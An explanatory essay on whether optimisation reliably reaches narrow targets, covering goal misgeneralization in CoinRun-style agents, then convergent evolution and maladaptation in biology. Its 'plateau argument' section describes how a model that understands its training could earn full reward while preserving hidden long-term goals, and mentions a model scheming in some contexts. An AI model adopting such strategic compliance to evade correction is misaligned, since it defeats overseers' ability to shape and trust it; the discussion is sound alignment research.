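In training, "reach the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" had all earned exactly the same reward. To find out which of these the agents had learned, the team made the end wall permeable. Agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases. The critic, a second part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and those estimates were unaffected by the coin. One training run had thus produced two different correlates of the target in the same system, with the agents' behaviour tracking movement to the right and the critic's estimates tracking the wall.

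A score that looks like partial success can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, and randomising more levels increased this further. The training pressure to seek the coin must have been slight, because an agent that runs right, survives every level and hits displaced coins by accident 55% of the time would lose less than 1% of its reward on the 2% mixture. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

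As with the single neuron, the useful data are the cases that separate the target from its correlates, so another hundred thousand levels with the coin at the end would not have helped. Even the randomised levels did not guarantee success, because countless odd rules would have fitted them as well. But "go to the coin" was presumably the simplest rule that still fitted.

Other tests by Langosco and colleagues were less encouraging. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner, until the region was quite large. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

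*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) states that, for training to reach the target, every goal that is easier to reach must conflict with it in some situation where the system does better by following the target. If goals with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, the number of easier goals doubles with each bit added to the target's description, so a 30-bit target has about a billion of them. If each new example ruled out half of the remaining goals, 30 examples would be enough. But the last few goals would match the target in almost every situation, and someone has to find the rare cases where they differ.

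### The plateau argument

Varying the coin's position during training fixed the problem in CoinRun because an agent that preferred the end of the level went there and lost reward. A system that understood its own training might collect the coin despite that preference, and training would then not correct it.

Suppose that a system wants something in the long run, such as as many paperclips as possible, and knows that training will change it if it scores badly. Its best plan is to earn full reward now and pursue paperclips later. The same plan suits a system that wants staples, or one that wants human welfare. If c stands for the system's capability and g for its goal, the reward R(g, c) then depends on c alone:

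∂R/∂g = 0

Greater capability improves the training score but a change of goals does not, so training would keep making the system more capable with no pressure on its goals. Adding levels in which the goals conflict would not help, since the system would fetch the coin in every level it recognised as training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach corner B of a grid, while its trainers reward it for reaching corner A. The robot gets five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B immediately, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Going to A first makes sense only if the system has a goal that extends beyond the next update, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification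 to end. The goal may then "crystallize", because training puts little pressure on it to change.

If such understanding arises late, reward has already shaped the goal, and the plateau preserves the result, good or bad. The 2019 paper describes a race between the system learning what its trainers want and the updates bringing its goal closer to that. It suggests that the knowledge may come first, since each mistake changes the parameters only slightly. Language models learn about machine learning in pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins, which gives knowledge a head start. But pre-training also gives them habits and preferences from human text, so their goals don't start out blank either.

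In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that goals would stay fixed even after that. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine adjusts their brain after every brick to make them stack better. The plateau argument implies that their altruism would stay unchanged as long as they always tried their best, but Carlsmith expects them to end up caring about bricks. The plateau argument assumes that a mind stores its goals separately from its skills. If the two are entangled, training can't improve the skills without also changing the goals.

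Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace. If paperclips and staples earn the same reward, nothing stops training from turning one goal into the other. A system that expected this would have less reason to play along with training, since the goal it was protecting would not survive. But if it stopped playing along, its reward would depend on its goal again, and the plateau of equal reward would disappear. Carlsmith does not claim to have resolved this circularity.

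Pressures other than reward also affect the outcome. On an exactly flat plateau, the outcome would depend on the search's own biases, as it did among the neuron's rules that fitted all the examples. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several such pressures. Habits from pre-training still strongly influence current models, because reinforcement learning does not push them all the way to optimal behaviour. A penalty on long reasoning works against hidden goals, since scheming takes extra reasoning, and motives that never affect behaviour in training may fade. But far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to a plain desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes that plain desire as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning, and *Physics of RL* explains why training on varied tasks might favour a motive that is useful in all of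 them.

None of these pressures reliably favours the goal that developers want. If the reward has flaws, a system that does what its developers intended will score slightly lower than one that seeks reward or schemes, which would put the intended goal just below the plateau. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the limits of reward. It doesn't show that the goals will be random, or that developers have no other way to influence them.

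There is still little evidence on whether systems reach the plateau. *Scheming AIs* (2023) reported no known case of scheming arising naturally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* has since described Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as scheming in some contexts, for values such as animal welfare, but rarely in general. Developers can also select on more than reward, by testing a model before release and retraining it if they dislike what they find. One such test credibly offers a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that only wants reward will accept the offer and expose itself, but a system that wants influence after release and a system with the intended values will both refuse.

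## Convergent evolution as evidence that narrow targets are found

Biologists have measured fitness landscapes for only a few positions in a gene at a time. Nobody can build every variant of something as complex as an eye or a brain, or rerun its evolution from the start. The nearest substitute is to compare separate lineages that faced similar problems. If many of them independently evolved the same solution, natural selection can presumably reach that solution with some reliability, even if it makes up a tiny share of the possible designs.

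### What counts as convergence

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Darwin thought it happened only "on a very limited scale", according to *Convergent evolution in angiosperms adapted to cold climates*, but biologists have since found many cases.

Similarity alone does not establish convergence, because species can inherit a shared feature from a common ancestor. Biologists call such features homologous. For example, the roughly ten thousand species of bird all inherited their feathers from one ancestor. A feature can be homologous at one level and convergent at another. Birds and bats inherited their forelimb bones from a common ancestor, but their forelimbs evolved into wings separately.

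Parallel evolution is similar change in closely related lineages, which start with much the same genes and body. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* traces the distinction between parallelism and convergence to anatomists of the late 1800s and considers whether the difference is real. The boundary is blurred because all known life is related, which is why *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* objects to calling any two lineages independent. For weighing evidence, it is more useful to ask how much of the solution the lineages had already inherited than whether their evolution was parallel or convergent.

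Each independent origin of a trait is a new observation. Suppose that under one theory every lineage has a one in two chance of evolving some trait, and under a rival theory the chance is one in a hundred. If one lineage evolves the trait, that favours the first theory by 50 to 1, and if another does so independently, the odds rise to 2,500 to 1. A lineage that inherited the trait adds no evidence, and one that inherited a partly evolved version multiplies the odds by much less than 50. *Parallel evolution of integrated craniofacial traits in trophic specialist pupfishes* accordingly treats convergence between lineages without a recent common ancestor as the strongest evidence that a trait is an adaptation.

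### Eyes

A much-cited survey from 1977 concluded that light-sensing organs had evolved 40 to 65 times, almost from nothing. In the 1990s, geneticists found that mutations in the same inherited gene, called *Pax-6* in vertebrates, damage the eyes of flies, mice and humans. The light-absorbing proteins have a common origin too. *The new biology*, which tells this history, concludes that only some parts of eyes were inherited from a common ancestor. Many lineages recruited their lens proteins separately, for example.

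The shared genes do not prove that the common ancestor had an eye. Nilsson explains in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (2009) that cells in a new place can start using an old set of control genes, and that experimenters have made flies and frogs grow eyes in abnormal positions by switching on such genes there. Eyes can therefore be convergent even if the lineages that evolved them started with many of the same parts. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression* reports that eyes evolved at least nine times in jellyfish alone, possibly building each time on existing light-sensing cells.

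Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long the climb to a good eye should take. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above it and dark pigment below. In their sequence the patch sinks into a pit, so that each cell receives light from fewer directions. The opening then narrows and a lens forms in it. They divided the whole transformation into steps that each change some length or protein density by 1%, and counted 1,829 steps. They also assumed weak selection and little variation, so that a trait changes by only 0.005% per generation. The number of generations n then follows from

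1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹

which gives about 364,000. For small sea animals that breed once a year, this is less than 400,000 years, a moment in geological terms.

The calculation assumes that selection always favours sharper vision and that every step sharpens it. It therefore estimates how long a lineage would take to complete the sequence of steps that Nilsson and Pelger had laid out, not how likely it is to do so. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports their figure but notes that the model covers only the geometry of the eye and leaves out the nerve circuits that use the image. Still, if a long series of small improvements leads to an eye from a starting point that many animals share, that would explain why eyes evolved so often.

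The type of eye a lineage evolves is less predictable. Chitons, small armoured molluscs with light sensors in their shells, evolved visual systems four separate times. Some have many simple eyespots and others have shell eyes with lenses. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) reports that the biologists who reconstructed this history had expected eyespots to be a stage on the way to shell eyes, but found that the two evolved along separate paths. They suspect that the number of slits in an ancestor's shell, through which the nerves pass, determined which type its descendants could evolve.

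### Swimmers and crabs

Sharks and dolphins have similar streamlined bodies, although their lineages separated more than 400 million years ago and the ancestors of dolphins were walking on land about 50 million years ago. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, had the same shape. The explanation is unusually clear because drag in water affects every fast swimmer in the same way. But all three groups are vertebrates, and squid, which are also fast, look quite different. Ancestry also shows in how the animals swim. A shark swings its tail from side to side, while a dolphin beats its tail up and down, the way a mammal's spine bends when it runs.

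Crabs are a more puzzling case. A typical crab has a wide, flat shell with its abdomen folded underneath, while lobsters and shrimps are long and roughly cylindrical. Wolfe, Luque and Bracken-Grissom (2021), in *How to become a crab*, counted at least five origins of the crab shape, in lineages that separated roughly 200 to 350 million years ago. King crabs, for instance, descend from hermit crabs. Wolfe and colleagues also counted at least seven losses, in which crab-shaped ancestors had longer, narrower descendants.

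Nobody knows why the crab shape keeps evolving. Javier Luque, one of the three, suggested to Scientific American that the advantage may be versatility. A lobster's big tail gets in the way of other changes, while a crab's legs are free to specialise in digging or paddling.

The count of origins depends on how biologists reconstruct the family tree. *A comprehensive and integrative reconstruction of evolutionary history for Anomura* reconstructed the ancestor of the false crabs (the group that includes king crabs and hermit crabs) as already crab-like. If that is right, three of the origins were returns to that earlier form. The count also depends on what qualifies as similar. *Morphological diversity in true and false crabs* compared body outlines and found that porcelain crabs overlapped with some true crabs but king crabs mostly did not. The analysis gave no further support for convergence.

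Taniguchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of sideways locomotion in crabs*, filmed one animal from each of 50 species of true crab and found that 35 walked mainly sideways and 15 mainly forwards. Mapping this onto the family tree, they inferred that sideways walking arose only once, about 200 million years ago, and that around ten lineages later went back to walking forwards. The false crabs that evolved a crab's shape did not evolve its sideways gait. King crabs mostly walk forwards, and porcelain crabs mostly walk backwards. The group in which sideways walking arose now has about 7,500 species, but they count as one success when judging convergence because the gait had a single origin.

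### Clever birds and clever mammals

According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots perform on a par with chimpanzees on tests of complex cognition, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and chimpanzees' brains weigh about 400 grams. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of nerve cells, while birds have clusters of cells without obvious layers.

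The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long argued about how much of their intelligence they inherited from it. In 1969 Harvey Karten showed that the wiring of a region in the bird brain resembles that of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited this wiring. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo's brain, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes three studies, published in *Science* in February 2025, that brought the two kinds of evidence together.

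One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory signals pass through a chain of three kinds of nerve cell. The first receives the signal, the second combines it with others and the third sends the result out. The team injected a chemical that marks cells formed at a particular time, to see when and where each kind developed. In the region of the chicken brain that Karten had studied, the receiving cells form first, but in mice other cells form before them. The equivalent part of a mouse embryo produces mainly the amygdala and areas involved in smell. Gene activity in the excitatory cells, which pass signals on, also differed greatly between chickens and mice.

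The inhibitory cells, which dampen signals, were much more alike. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues also found that birds shared most inhibitory cell types with mammals and reptiles, while many excitatory types had diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to analyze the DNA that controls gene activity and also found close similarities in inhibitory cells. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, from partly inherited components.

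This conclusion assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state openly, that inherited circuits should develop in the same places and in the same order. Some biologists instead treat cells with matching gene activity as homologous wherever they develop. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether the results favoured Puelles or Karten. The experiments also concern sensory circuits in chickens, mice and geckos, so they provide only indirect evidence about how crows and chimpanzees solve problems.

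Octopuses, a more distant comparison, open jars and solve puzzles with brains that have almost nothing in common with a vertebrate's except nerve cells. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches thinks there are few ways to build an intelligent brain within the vertebrates and many more outside them. If she is right, intelligence may be a fairly wide target, while the circuit that birds and mammals share is one that vertebrates in particular tend to reach.

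### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

All these cases come from lineages that survived, and nobody recorded their history. In the late 1980s the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment in which every attempt is on record. He founded twelve populations from one strain of *E. coli* and kept them in flasks with a little glucose. Each day someone moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over between six and seven generations. Samples frozen at regular intervals keep the ancestors alive.

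The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them came to grow faster on glucose than the ancestor, and their cells became larger. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that they were still improving after 61,500 generations, though biologists might once have expected them to reach their best fitness within a few thousand.

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew much larger. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years no other population had done so.

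The change may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing samples from different points in the successful population's history and letting them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor became able to use citrate, so the chance per cell was probably below about one in 2.8 trillion. Nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced new citrate users significantly more often than the early ones. Some mutation before generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve.

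This is contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier accidents or on features inherited from ancestors. The word can also mean an event that is merely unlikely, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* warns that arguments about evolution often confuse the two meanings. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that contingency between mutations requires epistasis, because without it earlier changes could not alter the value of later ones. Leon and colleagues add that the population had to keep its potential for the change until competition from other improvements subsided.

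Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the emphasis on contingency. In 2016 their group had grown *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as a dozen generations. Their result shows that the target is easy to reach when selection for it is strong and direct. It does not contradict the replays, where early and late samples faced the same conditions and only the late ones succeeded. How easily the target was reached depended on both the starting point and how the search was run.

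With twelve flasks, we can count the failures as well as the successes. One success in twelve is compatible with a true probability anywhere between 0.2% and 38%, using the usual 95% interval. Even for the improvement on glucose, which occurred in all twelve flasks, the result shows only that the probability was probably above 74%.

### From repeated success to reliability

Outside the laboratory, biologists rarely know how many lineages could have evolved a trait and did not. The odds of 2,500 to 1 for two independent origins assumed that only two lineages had the opportunity. If there were 200 such lineages and 198 failed, two successes are what the one-in-a-hundred theory predicts, and the evidence instead favors that theory by more than 10⁵⁵ to 1. Counting failures is difficult because biologists must decide which lineages had a real opportunity. A clam that lives buried in mud, for example,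 would gain little from a sharp eye, so its lack of one should not count as a failure.

Lineages can also evolve the same traits because they share the same limitations. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites a survey by Conte and colleagues, which found that more distantly related lineages less often use the same genes to evolve the same trait. Close relatives resemble repeated runs from nearly the same starting point. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* lists bias in how bodies develop, shared constraints and chance as alternative causes of similarity. The simulated tile shapes are an extreme example, since symmetric shapes kept prevailing without selection favoring them.

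A further difficulty is that biologists usually describe the target after seeing where lineages ended up. "An organ that forms images" covers far more designs than "a ball-shaped eye with one lens", so it is a much easier target to hit. The crab shape evolved at least five times, but the combination of crab shape and sideways walking evolved once.

Experiments avoid this problem by fixing the measurements in advance, and they show how much the level of description matters. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that a virus's history affected which genotypes evolved but not which phenotypes. *How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation* describes an experiment in which fruit flies from five places reached similar resistance to alcohol vapour within 18 generations of strong selection. The flies still differed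 in other tests of alcohol tolerance, so they had probably become resistant by different mechanisms. When other researchers ran a similar experiment on a second species, resistance rose in every population but not to the same level.

Convergence is evidence about how many starting points lead to a design, not about how good the design is. On a fitness landscape, it suggests a peak or group of peaks with a wide adaptive basin. High peaks often have wide basins, as in the landscape of the DHFR enzyme, but several lineages can also converge on a lower peak because it is easy to reach.

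### Gould, Conway Morris and the middle ground

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. He wrote in 1989 that any replay would lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). The citrate experiment is the closest anyone has come to such a replay. It supports Gould in one respect, because changes that had no visible effect on the outcome when they occurred determined what could evolve thousands of generations later.

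Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, draws the opposite conclusion from the many known cases of convergence. He points out in *Evolution* (2010) that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved rotary motors for swimming and adaptations to very salty and very hot water. *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* recounts his argument that something like humans would evolve again. The known cases of convergence are strong evidence that physics and chemistry make some solutions easy to find from many starting points. But they include only successes, and human-like intelligence, with language and cumulative technology, has appeared only once on Earth.

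In 2006 Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that seem to have arisen only once with 55 that arose repeatedly, and found that the unique ones tend to be much older. He favoured the explanation that the fossil record has lost the evidence of other early origins, especially in small groups that died out, though the pattern could also mean that early evolution was less repeatable. On his view, details and timing depend on history, but the main functional roles recur. Lost evidence may well explain many of the unique cases, but the record is also missing lineages that had the opportunity to make an innovation and never did.

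Jonathan Losos has studied the clearest natural replays, which occurred among the anole lizards of the Caribbean. On each of the four largest islands, anoles separately evolved similar sets of specialists, including short-legged species that creep along twigs and long-legged ones that run on the ground and lower trunks. Losos nevertheless expects convergence mainly when relatives with similar bodies meet similar conditions, and less between more distant lineages. His view fits the experiments and the brain studies better than either of the stronger positions. It also explains why Gould and Conway Morris could disagree about the same history, since broad functions recur more often than the particular lineages and structures that perform them.

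### Looking for pressures that would also act on AI

In 2023, AI alignment researchers proposed using convergent evolution to predict what advanced AI will be like. They compared themselves to alien scientists who have 3D models of animals but don't know Earth's physics. The aliens could infer something about how water resists a moving body from the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Similarly, features of minds and organisms that evolved repeatedly might reveal selection pressures that act on any system of that kind, whatever it is made of. The researchers suggested multicellularity, agency, intelligence and, much more speculatively, sentience as candidates.

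A selection pressure pulls a lineage towards a common form only once the lineage has entered that form's basin. Entering the basin for the body shape that sharks and dolphins share seems to require a backbone, so even a well-established case of convergence supports predictions only about systems that meet the entry conditions. These conditions are often hard to identify. One theory holds that the need to predict the behaviour of companions and rivals drives the evolution of intelligence. But octopuses are intelligent and mostly solitary, which suggests that a rich social life is at least not an entry condition.

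Biological and artificial systems differ, but evolution has searched through methods of control and information processing as well as body shapes, and some of the pressures on those methods may apply to artificial systems too. The proposal also gives a reason to doubt some familiar arguments about AI. Many authors assume, for example, that systems with almost any goal would converge on seeking power and resources. An argument for this needs to state which features a system must have before it faces that pressure, and show that AI systems will have them.

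All four candidates concern how a system is organised or what it can do, and none determines what the system will value. Whether kindness is convergent is a separate question, as is how far AI models converge with one another. For small models, at least, researchers can gather better evidence than the fossil record, because they can choose the target beforehand, repeat the training from different starting points and count the runs that miss.

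## Persistent maladaptation as evidence that narrow targets are missed

To judge how reliable natural selection is, we need to examine its failures as well as the successes of convergent evolution. Failures are harder to recognise, because an organism that looks poorly adapted may be well adapted to something the observer has overlooked.

Maladaptation is a trait or state of a population that is clearly worse for fitness than an alternative that could exist. The alternative must be stated, and it must be better for the whole organism. Rubisco, for example, is the enzyme with which plants and many bacteria capture carbon dioxide. In *Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco*, Zhou and Whitney (2019) selected a mutant that worked up to 27% faster than the original, but cells could assemble 40% less of it. The original looks inferior if only speed is measured, but if output is speed times amount,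 cells with the mutant would capture about 24% less carbon (1.27 × 0.6 = 0.76).

When a better alternative does exist, there are several reasons why a population may not reach it:

| Cause | Why the alternative does not spread | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Local peak | Every small step towards it lowers fitness | A larger jump or a detour |
| Missing variation | No suitable mutation is present | New mutations, or mating with another population |
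| Drift and weak selection | Chance outweighs a small advantage | A larger population |
| Changed environment | Inherited traits suit earlier conditions | Time, if the population survives |
| Conflict between levels of selection | A gene spreads although it harms its carriers | Other genes that suppress it |
| Stronger selection elsewhere | Bigger improvements to other parts win | Recombination, or using up the bigger improvements |

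### A nerve and a code

The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most muscles of the larynx. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs straight from the brain to a gill, passing behind an artery. As the ancestors of mammals evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down into the chest and the nerve stayed hooked around one of them. In a giraffe, the resulting detour is several metres long.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve can take a direct route. In somewhat under 1% of people, the right nerve runs straight to the larynx because the artery it normally loops around has developed in the wrong place. These people can speak normally, but the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet. Nobody knows of a mutation that frees the nerve and leaves the artery in its normal place, and a nerve can't move past an artery in small steps that are each useful. A local peak is therefore a plausible explanation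 for the detour. However, nobody has measured how much the detour reduces a giraffe's survival or reproduction, and the nerve also serves the windpipe and gullet along the way, so selection for a shorter nerve may be very weak as well as blocked.

The genetic code is easier to compare with its alternatives. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each of the 64 triplets, called codons, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". Nearly all organisms use the same code. Cells sometimes misread a codon, and the code limits the damage because codons that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or a chemically similar one.

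Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, review two well-known estimates of how well the genetic code tolerates errors. Haig and Hurst found that about one random code in 10,000 did better than the real one. Freeland and Hurst, who gave more weight to the most common kinds of misreading, put the figure at about one in a million. Even that figure leaves more than two trillion better codes, because there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids among the real code's groups of codons. Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, point out that such comparisons also covered only a small part of the possible codes.

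Novozhilov and colleagues then simulated improving the real code and random ones by swapping the amino acids assigned to different groups of codons. The real code was about halfway from a random code to the top of its local peak, and that peak was only moderately high. Random codes that started out as error-tolerant as the real one usually ended up higher.

So if only error tolerance mattered, the code would be partway up a slope with open paths above it. But a swap changes a great many proteins at once, most of which worked well before, so the code is probably stuck on a local peak in the whole organism's fitness. Francis Crick called this explanation the frozen accident. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, cite two kinds of evidence for it. Engineered organisms with reassigned codons survive but have measurably lower fitness, and most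 natural departures from the standard code reassign only stop codons, which leaves existing proteins almost unchanged.

Seo and colleagues doubt that the genetic code is far from the best available. A code that did nothing but limit errors would use one amino acid for everything, and no organism could build useful proteins with it. They therefore also scored codes on how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches its abundance in the proteins of 28 species. On the combined score, the real code is near an optimum. Part of this match may be circular, since the proteins evolved under the same code. Seo and colleagues reduced the problem by using measured protein abundances for 13 of the species, but they acknowledge that they can't eliminate it. A code may also make proteins easier to improve. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* reports that error-tolerant codes tend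 to produce smoother fitness landscapes, but that the real code is probably not one in a million in this respect. The real code clearly misses if the target is maximum error tolerance, but it may not miss by much if the target is something else.

### An easy repair that blocked a better one

Researchers can watch whether a population of bacteria evolves a good solution or a poor one. In *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019) disabled the enzyme DHFR in *E. coli* by changing one amino acid, which cut the enzyme's efficiency at least ten-thousandfold. The bacteria could then grow only with a supplement of substances that DHFR normally helps to make, above all thymine, which cells need for DNA. The researchers tested three different replacement amino acids, with six cultures of each. For about 50 days, a robot halved the dose of supplement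 whenever a culture grew fast enough.

The best solution was to repair DHFR. In two of the three versions, a change to a single DNA letter would have restored the original enzyme, but no culture acquired it. Three cultures, all with the same version, acquired a different amino acid at the damaged position. The new enzyme had well under 1% of the normal efficiency, but when Rodrigues and Shakhnovich put the same change into ordinary bacteria, the bacteria grew at 92% of the normal rate without any supplement.

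Twelve other cultures adapted without repairing DHFR. All 12 had mutations in the gene *thyA*, and 11 also had mutations in the gene *deoB*. Most came to need hundreds of times less supplement than before, but the evolved bacteria still could not grow without it, and at low doses they grew at about half the normal rate.

The *thyA* enzyme makes the cell's own supply of a thymine compound, but it uses up a form of folate that only DHFR can regenerate. A cell without DHFR is therefore better off with *thyA* broken, as long as it gets thymine from outside. Losing *deoB* then stops the cell from breaking down a sugar it needs to use that thymine. But once *thyA* is lost, the cell still needs outside thymine even if DHFR is repaired.

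Rodrigues and Shakhnovich think the poor solution usually arrived first mainly because many different mutations can break a gene, while very few can repair a particular enzyme. One of the three versions already had a mutation in *thyA* at the start, which may have made its cultures more likely to reach the poor solution. Breaking *thyA* was a dead end that the cultures could survive only because the experimenters supplied thymine in the medium.

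### Too little variation and too few individuals

Sometimes the better alternative never appears. *Drosophila birchii*, a fruit fly of the Australian rainforest, dies in dry air much sooner than its widespread relatives. In 2003, Ary Hoffmann, Rebecca Hallas and colleagues reported that they had bred from the most resistant flies for more than 30 generations without increasing the population's resistance, which suggested that the species had no useful variation left. In 2014, Belinda van Heerwaarden and Carla Sgrò did increase resistance in the same species by using moderately dry air instead of extremely dry air, so the variation a population appears to have depends on the test.

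The kinds of mutation a species tends to produce also matter. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on *E. coli* strains with altered DNA-copying machinery. Strains that exaggerated the species' usual mutation bias had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations available, presumably because earlier evolution had already used up many of the mutations the bias favours. Strains that mostly produced the rarer kinds had more.

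Even when useful variation exists, selection can act on it only if its effect on fitness is larger than about 1/N, where N is the population size. Below that threshold, chance dominates. The threshold is 0.0002% for a population of half a million bacteria and 4% for a population of 25 large mammals, so in the mammals a gene that lowers fitness by 2% can spread through the whole population almost as easily as a harmless one.

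By the early 1990s only 20 to 30 Florida panthers were left, and many had heart defects, undescended testicles or poor sperm. In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas. *Genetic Restoration of the Florida Panther* (Johnson, Onorato and colleagues, 2010) reports that the population then tripled, its genetic diversity doubled and the defects became less common. Better habitat protection may explain some of the growth. But kittens with Texan ancestry survived better than those without it, which is good evidence that the population had lost gene versions it needed.

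### A gene that gains when its carriers lose

Selection also acts on genes within an organism, and a gene can spread by getting into more than the usual half of the organism's offspring. A male house mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype passes it to about 90% of his offspring. Many versions of the haplotype kill any embryo that inherits two copies.

The damage at equilibrium is easy to calculate. If males transmit the haplotype with probability m, females transmit it half the time and mice mate at random, the share of adults that carry it settles at

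H = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

When m = 0.9, two-thirds of adults are carriers and one embryo in five dies. Wild populations usually have far fewer carriers, for reasons biologists still debate. The population stays worse off because selection on the gene opposes selection on the mouse, even though no fitness valley separates the population from the better state and every adult already has the harmless version of the DNA.

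### When other improvements pay more

A part of an organism can also stay defective while the organism as a whole improves. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, studied this in the machinery of about 200 genes that *E. coli* uses to translate genes into proteins. They replaced one component, the protein EF-Tu, with versions from other bacteria and a reconstructed ancestral version. Two of the replacements changed fitness by 3% or less, one lowered it by 19%, and two lowered it by about 35%. They then let ten populations of each strain, and ten of a control strain, evolve for 1,000 generations, and sequenced 36 of the 60 populations.

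Nearly all the populations became fitter, but not all of them repaired their translation machinery. The 18 sequenced populations with little or no damage to that machinery had no detectable mutations in translation genes. The 18 badly damaged ones had 27 such mutations, as well as extra copies of the region around the EF-Tu gene. Only 14 of the 27 mutations took over their populations, 12 of them in the first wave of change. After about one such mutation had taken over in each population, the translation machinery practically stopped improving, while mutations in other parts of the cell kept spreading.

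The explanation is that these bacteria do not mix their genes, so useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine, and their descendants compete. Suppose one mutation improves translation and raises fitness by 1%, while another improves something else and raises it by 3%. If their carriers start out equally common, the second group outnumbers the first by about 22,000 to 1 after 500 generations. The translation mutation disappears even though it was beneficial. Venkataram and colleagues call this evolutionary stalling.

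Three findings together suggest, though none is conclusive alone, that in at least some populations the translation machinery more likely stalled than ran out of possible improvements. Three of the six sequenced populations with the 19% defect never completed a repair that others of the same strain did. In three populations, a second translation mutation began to spread but then lost to cells with improvements elsewhere. In Lenski's long-running experiment, even *E. coli* with normal translation machinery acquired beneficial mutations in translation genes.

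The defect reduces fitness by an estimated 0.5% to 19% compared with bacteria that have the best possible translation machinery. The upper figure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that no mutation outside the recognised translation genes helped repair the defect.

Stalling can be temporary, because smaller improvements can compete again once the large ones have spread. This happened with two genes unrelated to translation. It did not happen with translation within 1,000 generations, and it could take much longer if the environment keeps creating opportunities for large improvements elsewhere. Overall fitness rose steadily throughout the experiment, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the stall.

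### Is rubisco a failure?

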